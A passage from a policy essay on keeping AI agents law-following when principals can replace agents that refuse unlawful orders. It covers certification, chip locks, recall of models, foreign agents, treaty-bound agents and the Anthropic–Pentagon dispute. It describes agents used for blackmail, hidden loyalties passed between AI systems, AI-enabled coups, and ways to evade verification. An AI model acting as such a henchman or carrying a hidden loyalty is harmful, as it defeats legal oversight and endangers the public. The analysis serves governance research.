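Now suppose the bakery switches to the agent that collects debts by blackmail. This agent has no credential, and if the bakery attaches the certified agent's credential, it won't match the model the computer reports. The dealer's agent refuses the order and explains why. The bakery can go back to its certified agent, have a person buy the oven, or look for a dealer that doesn't check.

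Such refusals make a less constrained agent less useful for lawful work. In an earlier example, an agent's lawful work was worth $500,000 a year to a company. If the other parties to 30% of that work refused to deal with a replacement, the company would lose $150,000 a year. That loss would deter a company from replacing its agent to gain $100,000 a year from small frauds, but not one that expected to gain $900,000.

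The bakery could avoid the loss by keeping the certified agent for purchases and using the other one only to collect debts. That agent could threaten the café's manager from an anonymous account, since a blackmailer has no reason to show a credential. Identity checks only protect people who are free to refuse a deal, so they don't protect victims of blackmail, theft or hacking.

A certified agent might also unknowingly carry out part of another agent's plan. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that when several agents divide up a task, each may conclude that its own step is legal even though the combined result is not. They also warn about forged IDs and attackers who change an agent's configuration. The check in the fifth step is useless if the bakery can make its computer misreport what it is running.

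Dealers may have little reason to check. If this dealer earns $2,000 on an oven, it loses that money by turning the bakery away, and the bakery will probably buy from a competitor. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* mentions escrow, in which a third party typically holds the payment until the seller delivers. A dealer who is sure of getting paid has even less reason to care how the buyer's agent treats other people. Private businesses would probably refuse uncertified agents only if the law required it or made them liable for dealing with one. Governments could start refusing uncertified agents without such a law, because they buy a great deal and can set conditions for their suppliers.

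The testing body would also become powerful. It could stop a business from buying or selling through its agent by canceling a credential, and the registry's records could show whose agent made each purchase. Competition among testing bodies would limit this power, but developers might then take their agents to the most lenient body, much as car owners in New York could take a failed car to another garage.

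### Chips that run only certified agents

The most capable AI systems run on specialized chips, usually in large data centers. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this hardware easier to regulate than other parts of AI development, because officials can detect and count it, sellers can deny it to particular buyers, and few companies make it. They suggest that manufacturers could design chips that won't run an AI agent unless a public or private body has certified it as law-following. They compare this to the iPhone, whose hardware helps Apple control which apps people can install.

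The duty would fall on chipmakers and data centers, so principals would have fewer places to run a less constrained agent. If only certified agents were available, coverage would depend almost entirely on how good the certification was. No American or European law requires chips to do this.

A chip can't check directly whether an agent obeys the law. It could compare a fingerprint of the model's weights with a list of approved fingerprints, but changing even one weight would change the fingerprint. A hospital that adapted a certified model to its own records would need a new certificate, as would a researcher after every experiment. The same weights can also behave differently under different instructions, so if the fingerprint covered only the weights, a principal could try to persuade the certified agent to commit the offense. Including the instructions in the fingerprint would mean that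 ordinary customers needed approval to change them.

Curl and Rozenshtein observe that interventions become blunter the further they are from the person using the AI. A rule for chips affects everyone who uses them, including the great majority who never wanted an agent to do anything unlawful. It would also let whoever controls the list of approved agents decide which agents anyone could run, lawful or not.

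Principals could get round the rule with chips that manufacturers sold before it took effect, chips from a country without it, or models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. A small model may be enough to backdate an invoice, which requires much less computing power than planning a sophisticated cyberattack. The rule is therefore better suited to crimes that only the most capable agents can commit.

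### Models that nobody can recall

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could take a model off the market. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models after an export-control order on June 12. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions after Anthropic* (2026), dated June 30, reports that the Commerce Department reviewed national security concerns and then lifted the restrictions, less than three weeks after the order.

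The order was effective because Anthropic controlled access to both models. Customers had no copies of their own, so the government needed only one company to comply. But customers could still use other developers' models, and removing one model does not necessarily raise coverage. Suppose nine of the ten agents on the market refuse an unlawful act. Removing the willing agent raises coverage from 90% to 100%, while removing one that refuses lowers it to about 89%. The episode shows that such an order can work. But the government acted over national security, not because the models were unusually willing to break the law, so the episode doesn't show that governments would use such orders to remove the willing agents.

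The same order would have achieved much less against an open-weight model. A developer can delete its copy and ask websites to stop hosting the model, but people who have downloaded it can keep using it and pass it on. Removing the model from the main websites would raise t, perhaps from a few minutes' work to a few hours'. That might deter Shah's employer but probably not someone planning a major fraud.

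A law could still regulate future releases. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) argues that open generative AI models should meet the same legal and ethical standards as closed ones, with a narrow exemption for genuine noncommercial research under strict conditions. Atkinson thinks leading supporters of open models underestimate how many people will deliberately misuse the models. The EU's more lenient AI Act exempts developers of open models from some documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

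Atkinson agrees that openness has benefits. Researchers can repeat experiments on a model that doesn't change without warning, study its inner workings, and keep sensitive data on their own computers. Some of that research could make agents follow the law more reliably. The exemption would preserve some of these benefits, but many people outside research have lawful reasons to run a model privately. For example, a clinic that doesn't want to send patients' records to an AI company would not qualify for the exemption.

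Old models matter less for some crimes as time passes. A model downloaded in 2026 will be weak compared with the agents of 2029, including those that banks and police use to detect crime. For offenses that require outwitting such agents, strict rules for new releases could gradually make up for the models already in circulation. But a model that can backdate an invoice today will still be able to do so in 2029, so rules for future releases cannot restore complete coverage for offenses that simple.

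### Agents that are lawful somewhere else

A principal can also switch to an agent in another country. Hiring a chauffeur from abroad involves visas and travel, but a company in Lyon can rent an AI agent on a server in Ohio as easily as one in Paris. If France required every agent to refuse unlawful orders and Ohio didn't, the company might still be able to rent an agent from Ohio that would obey them.

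The foreign agent might follow its own country's laws perfectly. Suppose a manager wants an agent to judge from video calls which employees are bored or unhappy. The EU's AI Act forbids using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, but no general federal law in the United States does. An agent that obeyed American law could do this analysis for the company in Lyon, and its developer could truthfully describe it as law-following. A credential would have to specify which country's law the agent follows, and agents would have to work out which country's law applies to each task.

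Duties on users work better here than duties on developers. A French court may have no practical power over a developer in Ohio, but it can fine a company in Lyon for using that developer's agent. The EU's AI Act partly takes this approach. It covers organizations in the EU that use AI systems, as well as suppliers and users elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. Officials still have to discover that the company used the agent, which may be difficult if the only evidence is on a foreign server.

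Governments can also put pressure on foreign suppliers. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention that "middle powers", countries that don't lead in AI but have valuable markets, could admit only AI agents that meet certain standards. A large supplier with many lawful customers in Europe would have a strong reason to comply. But a principal who wanted a serious crime committed would look for a small company that sells AI henchmen over the internet, and that company has no such business to lose.

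### Agreements between rivals

Shah's employer can change chauffeurs without objection because nobody is watching for the change. Two rivals who had both promised to use law-following agents would have a reason to watch each other. O'Keefe has used the example of two AI companies that agree to share their future profits and adopt common safety measures, so that neither has to race the other. Each worries that the other's AI will cheat, for instance by secretly earning money and sending it straight to the company's shareholders so that it never counts toward the shared profits.

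O'Keefe proposes that both companies promise that every sufficiently advanced agent they "train, use, benefit from, or deploy" will be law-following. They would instruct these agents to treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector, sworn to confidentiality, could examine the agents and how the companies developed them. Because the promise covers agents that a company benefits from, a company would also break it by switching to a contractor that ran an AI henchman for it, even though the company would not be using the henchman directly.

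O'Keefe doesn't expect such an agreement to work perfectly. Inspectors can't examine agents they don't know about, and a third company that hadn't signed could use any agent it liked. But to be useful, the agreement only needs to cover the agents that the two companies could use against each other.

Maas and Olasunkanmi apply a similar idea to countries, proposing that states deploy agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would identify the parts of the treaty that might apply, interpret them, consult other legal sources if the text was unclear, and estimate the risk of a violation. It would refuse if the risk was above an agreed level. They consider today's agents too unreliable for this.

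A state that wanted to violate the treaty could switch agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that it could give the task to another government department if the treaty covered only some of its agents. It could also run unconstrained agents in a hidden data center, or use agents that nominally belonged to a private company and deny any connection with them. The treaty could prevent the first of these by covering every agent the state deploys. Large data centers are hard to hide, partly because they use so much electricity. Privately owned agents are a harder problem, because an investigator who traced a cyberattack to one would still have to prove that the state was behind it.

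If a state has declared an agent, inspectors could check that its weights still match the approved version. Another suggestion is to require declared agents to connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of their legal judgments with those of an independent AI agent. Both methods would reveal changes to declared agents but not the existence of undeclared ones.

A state might also abandon its treaty-bound agents openly. Many treaties allow members to withdraw, and a state that has lawfully withdrawn can replace its agents with less constrained ones. Banning withdrawal would make a state's promise to use constrained agents more credible, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitments made through AI can backfire by leaving no way out of a dangerous situation and by enabling extortion and brinkmanship. A notice period might be a reasonable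 compromise. For example, requiring a state to keep its agents bound for a year after announcing its withdrawal would give the other members time to prepare. However, a government determined to use unconstrained agents might not wait that long.

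## Governments that replace agents who refuse

Liability, testing rules and treaties need governments to enforce them, so they protect people least when the principal is a government. A president who wants something unlawful done can dismiss an official who refuses, appoint a replacement, and influence whether prosecutors charge anyone for it.

### Why liability deters officials less

In the United States, people can't sue the federal government or a state unless it has agreed to let them, a rule called sovereign immunity. Congress allows many suits over federal employees' carelessness but not over most policy decisions, and some states allow very few suits.

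A victim can try suing the official instead. Section 1983, a federal statute, allows suits against state and local officials who violate constitutional rights. Victims of federal officials have to rely on *Bivens*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision that the Court has since cut back severely. Both groups of officials also have qualified immunity, so they are liable only if they violated a right that was already clearly established.

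Officials who lose these cases rarely pay, because their employers usually indemnify them. The legal scholar Joanna Schwartz studied large American police departments between 2006 and 2011 and found that officers paid about 0.02% of the money that went to victims. At that rate, an officer would pay $200 of a $1 million judgment. Indemnification helps victims, since few officers could pay $1 million, but it removes most of the deterrent.

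Prison is different because an employer can't serve an official's sentence. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials". But federal prosecutors work under the president, and the Justice Department has maintained since 1973 that it can't prosecute a sitting president. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts.

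Subordinates don't share that immunity, but a president can pardon them for federal crimes, even before a trial. In December 1992 President George H.W. Bush pardoned Caspar Weinberger, a former defense secretary who was less than two weeks from trial on charges of lying about secret arms sales to Iran. Suppose an official thinks following an order carries a 20% chance of prison. If the official is also 90% sure of a pardon, the risk falls to 2%.

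### The dismissals of October 1973

President Richard Nixon once had to ask three officials before one carried out his order. Archibald Cox, a special prosecutor, was investigating the burglary of the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building and had demanded recordings of Nixon's conversations. Nixon offered summaries instead, which a senator would check against the recordings, but Cox refused them.

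On Saturday, October 20, 1973, Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Cox. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would dismiss Cox only for extraordinary improprieties, and he resigned rather than obey. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. Robert Bork, the next in line, believed that the president was entitled to dismiss Cox, and signed the dismissal letter that evening.

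In the model's terms, Nixon met two refusals and found a willing agent on the third try, within hours. The refusals did not save Cox's job, but they hurt Nixon badly. Within a week, a poll for NBC News found that 44% of Americans wanted Congress to impeach him and 43% did not. The House Judiciary Committee began to consider impeachment before the end of the month. Three days after the dismissals, Nixon's lawyer told a court that the president would hand over the recordings.

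In November a federal judge ruled that dismissing Cox had been illegal, because a Justice Department regulation protecting the special prosecutor was still in force. By then Bork had appointed a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, and the White House had promised not to remove him without broad agreement among congressional leaders. Jaworski demanded more recordings, and in July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Nixon to surrender them. Nixon resigned in August after one of them revealed his part in the cover-up. His successor, Gerald Ford, pardoned him a month later.

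Replacing Richardson did not end the matter because Nixon could not also replace the judges, Congress or the voters. It's hard to say how much the refusals added to the outcry, since dismissing Cox would have caused one even if Richardson had done it. But an attorney general who resigns over an order gives the public reason to question it. If an AI agent had refused, the only evidence might have been a line in a log on a government computer, and Nixon could have kept trying other agents without anyone outside the White House knowing.

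### Doing without other people's cooperation

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and that some may refuse. In August 1991, for example, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit did not storm the parliament building where the opposition had gathered. Workers outside government can also resist, which makes a country less valuable to whoever seizes it. If AI henchmen did all of these people's jobs, the leader would not need to persuade any of them.

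Suppose an unlawful plan needs 100 officials, with no time to replace any of them, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Now suppose copies of one AI model do all 100 jobs, and the model has a 5% chance of refusing. The copies will probably all make the same decision, so the plan has about a 95% chance of going ahead. The 0.6% figure is too low for real officials, because they influence one another and a careful plotter will have chosen them for their loyalty. But 100 officials are still much less likely to all go along with the plan than 100 copies of one model.

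*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, identifies three ways AI could make this easier. Leaders could deploy AI systems openly loyal to them. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public, and those systems could pass it on to the ones they help design. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is very good at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. Openly loyal systems are closest to Shah's second chauffeur, because the leader uses them to replace people who might refuse.

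Much of this could happen without a coup. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine AI agents at the tax agency that pick the president's opponents for audits and leave no record of a decision to do so. They also adapt a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders a Navy commando unit to assassinate a rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, whereas AI commandos could not be imprisoned.

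### The prisoner who needs medicine

A government can also weaken the law's protection without meaning to, just by giving an official's job to an AI agent. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner in a state that has very strong sovereign immunity.

1. The prisoner has to take a medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight.
2. The prisoner says something disrespectful to a guard, and the warden decides to make an example of them.
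3. The warden forges a note in which the prison doctor tells the pharmacist to withhold the medicine. The pharmacist believes it.
4. The prisoner calls a lawyer to seek an emergency court order, but the lawyer can't call back until the next day. The damage is permanent.

Whether the prisoner gets any compensation depends on what kind of warden forged the note.

| Possible source of compensation | Human warden | AI warden |
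|---|---|---|
| The warden | Liable under Section 1983 | Not liable, because the statute covers only a "person" |
| The state, as a defendant | Immune | Immune |
| The state, by indemnifying the warden | Probably pays | Owes nothing, because the warden isn't liable |
| The pharmacist | Not liable, because the note was convincing | Not liable, because the note was convincing |

Qualified immunity probably wouldn't protect the human warden, because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that prison officials may not intentionally interfere with treatment a doctor has prescribed. When the AI warden interferes in the same way, no one owes the prisoner damages.

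The example assumes that no human told the AI warden to punish the prisoner. If the head of the state's prisons had given that order and the prisoner could prove it, the prisoner could sue that person. A legislature could close the gap by accepting liability for AI officials as if they were human. That would compensate the next prisoner but might not prevent the loss of their eyesight. O'Keefe and colleagues would rather bar AI agents from such jobs unless they are demonstrably and rigorously law-following, much as the law already bars people with certain convictions from many government posts.

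### Whether officials refuse more often than AI agents would

The human warden in this story broke the law too, and human officials have often carried out far worse orders. In March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. A few soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter crew landed to rescue some villagers, but most of the killing had already happened. The army convicted only one soldier, Lieutenant William Calley. President Nixon quickly had Calley moved from a military prison to house arrest, and Calley was free within four years.

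The historian Christopher Browning describes an even lower rate of refusal in a German police battalion. In July 1942 its commander told about 500 men that they were to murder the Jews of Józefów, in Poland, and offered to excuse older men who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen stepped forward at first, even though they apparently had little to fear from refusing. The example also shows a limit of law-following agents, since an agent that obeyed the law as the Nazi state interpreted it might have carried out the order.

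The safeguard that AI henchmen would remove is therefore weaker than it sounds, and AI agents might improve on it. As O'Keefe and colleagues argue, designers can make an agent more law-abiding than Holmes's bad man. Every copy of that agent would be equally reliable. If a model refuses an unlawful plan 99.9% of the time, the plan has about a 0.1% chance of going ahead, compared with 0.6% for the 100 independent officials.

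Aithos's tests suggest that level of reliability is still far off for most laws. The buyer also has to want reliable refusal. A government can specify in a contract what its AI agents will refuse, which it can't do with its soldiers' consciences, and it can look for another supplier if it doesn't like what the first one offers.

### Anthropic and the defense department

In 2026 the United States government looked for an AI supplier other than Anthropic. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models for some time, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of what went wrong.

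Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the department used its models. In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept these two.

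Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the law had not caught up with AI, because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defense, but considered today's AI too unreliable for them.

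The department held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how to fight wars, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. AFPI, a policy institute that supported the government in court, argued that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

The department said it wanted only lawful uses, and Anthropic believed that its main example of unacceptable surveillance was legal. The parties therefore disagreed about who decides which lawful uses are allowed. The case shows a principal switching suppliers, but the switch alone does not show an unlawful purpose. An agent that refused only unlawful orders would have satisfied the department's stated demand.

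At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Two days after the meeting, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei refused in a statement and offered to help the department move to another provider.

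### What the government did to Anthropic

Shah's employer can only fire the first chauffeur. The government also tried to stop other people from hiring Anthropic.

| Measure | Effect | Court decisions so far |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's directive, February 27 | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out | A district court blocked it in August |
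| Hegseth's directive, February 27 | Barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic | The same court struck it down |
| Designation under a defense procurement statute, March 3 | Excluded Anthropic from work on the department's national security systems | The same court struck it down |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Excluded Claude from the department's supply chain | An appeals court upheld it in September |

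Anthropic told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Over 100 of its business customers contacted the company with concerns about the measures, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

In the model, the principal bears the cost of switching, but a government can impose a much larger cost on the supplier that refuses. Other suppliers will notice, and if they loosen their terms to avoid the same treatment, coverage falls for every later request. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic has argued that the September ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

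Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She noted that a senior official had emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But the ruling did not stop the government from replacing Anthropic. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

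The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. It took seriously Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. But Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the concern is about the model's training, because a model can refuse in the middle of an operation without its developer doing anything. That is a drawback of agent-side constraints in the military, though the two restrictions in dispute were contract terms.

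Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's actions a "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018.

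### The turn to OpenAI

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day Hegseth's deadline expired. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI claims that its contract has more guardrails than Anthropic's did. It lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

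The published contract language on weapons is narrower than that list. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes won't loosen the restriction.

A few days later, on March 2, the parties made the language on surveillance stricter, adding that the department may not deliberately track or monitor Americans, including by buying commercial data about them. Buying such data was Amodei's example of something the law allows. The department also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

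OpenAI has more technical control than Anthropic had. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the department. Anthropic had handed over a model and relied on the department to keep its promises. But Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that observers suspected OpenAI's safeguards were weaker, because Hegseth had just refused to concede the same points to Anthropic. OpenAI accepted the department's principle, but it has published only parts of the contract, so it's unclear whether the department ended up with a less constrained agent.

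Switching was also slow. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was nearly complete. Seven months is far longer than the few minutes a person needs to change AI agents. But the delay protected people from the disputed uses only if the department followed Anthropic's terms in the meantime, which Anthropic could not check.

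### Conditions that Congress could set

If a government can't reliably deter itself, someone it can't dismiss has to set the rules. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest Congress, which controls the money that federal agencies need to buy and run AI agents. Congress could provide that money only for law-following agents, and require the government to prove by a specified evaluation method that agents are law-following before deploying them. They feel strongly about requiring this for agents that carry out surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, policing and imprisonment, but would probably not require it for an agent that writes leaflets for national parks.

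A condition of this kind would cover every agent the government paid for, so the government could not avoid it by changing suppliers. It would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic, because an agent that obeys the law will carry out lawful surveillance. Congress would also have to change the law. If it banned agencies from buying Americans' location records without a warrant, a law-following agent would refuse to analyze records bought that way, and "all lawful uses" would no longer include that analysis.

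It is harder to decide what the law requires. An executive order of February 2025 makes the legal views of the president and attorney general binding on executive branch employees. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved brutal interrogation methods in a memo that the department later withdrew. An agent that deferred to the department would have accepted the memo, while one that relied on its own reading of the law might have refused an order that the president's lawyers considered legal. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan see good arguments that a law-following requirement wouldn't intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, but they list the question as unresolved.

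Someone would also have to check that agencies kept to the condition. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who look for waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, reasoning that the president could give notice and dismiss them again. The Government Accountability Office would be harder to replace because it works for Congress and the president can't remove its head.

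A stricter rule would require Congress to approve each major deployment, such as giving AI agents the power to make arrests or control armed drones. How much this constrains the president would depend on what happens when Congress doesn't act. Under the rules for foreign arms sales, a sale goes ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Congress voted to block several sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but failed to override President Trump's vetoes. If a deployment instead needed a new law, the president would have to win a majority in each chamber, and the human officials would stay in place if Congress did nothing.

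Congress would have to specify in its approval which unlawful orders the agents must refuse. Otherwise, an agency could win approval for a strict agent and then install a looser one. Naming a particular model would be impractical because developers replace their models every few months. An agency could also avoid the vote by automating a few posts at a time, unless the rule applied to their combined total. A Congress controlled by the president's party might approve almost anything, although it would have to do so on the record.

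O'Keefe and colleagues doubt it would be wise to stop governments from using AI agents at all, as some people would prefer, but they don't rule it out. Citizens would miss out on faster and better public services, officials might need trusted AI to supervise private companies' AI systems, and rival countries might use AI agents anyway.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no one could control the whole force through a hidden loyalty in one company's systems. This would help if an unlawful operation needed all the systems to cooperate. But if any one system could carry it out alone, more suppliers would give a leader more agents to try. To get this protection, a government would have to divide the work so that no supplier's agents could take over a task that another supplier's agents had refused.
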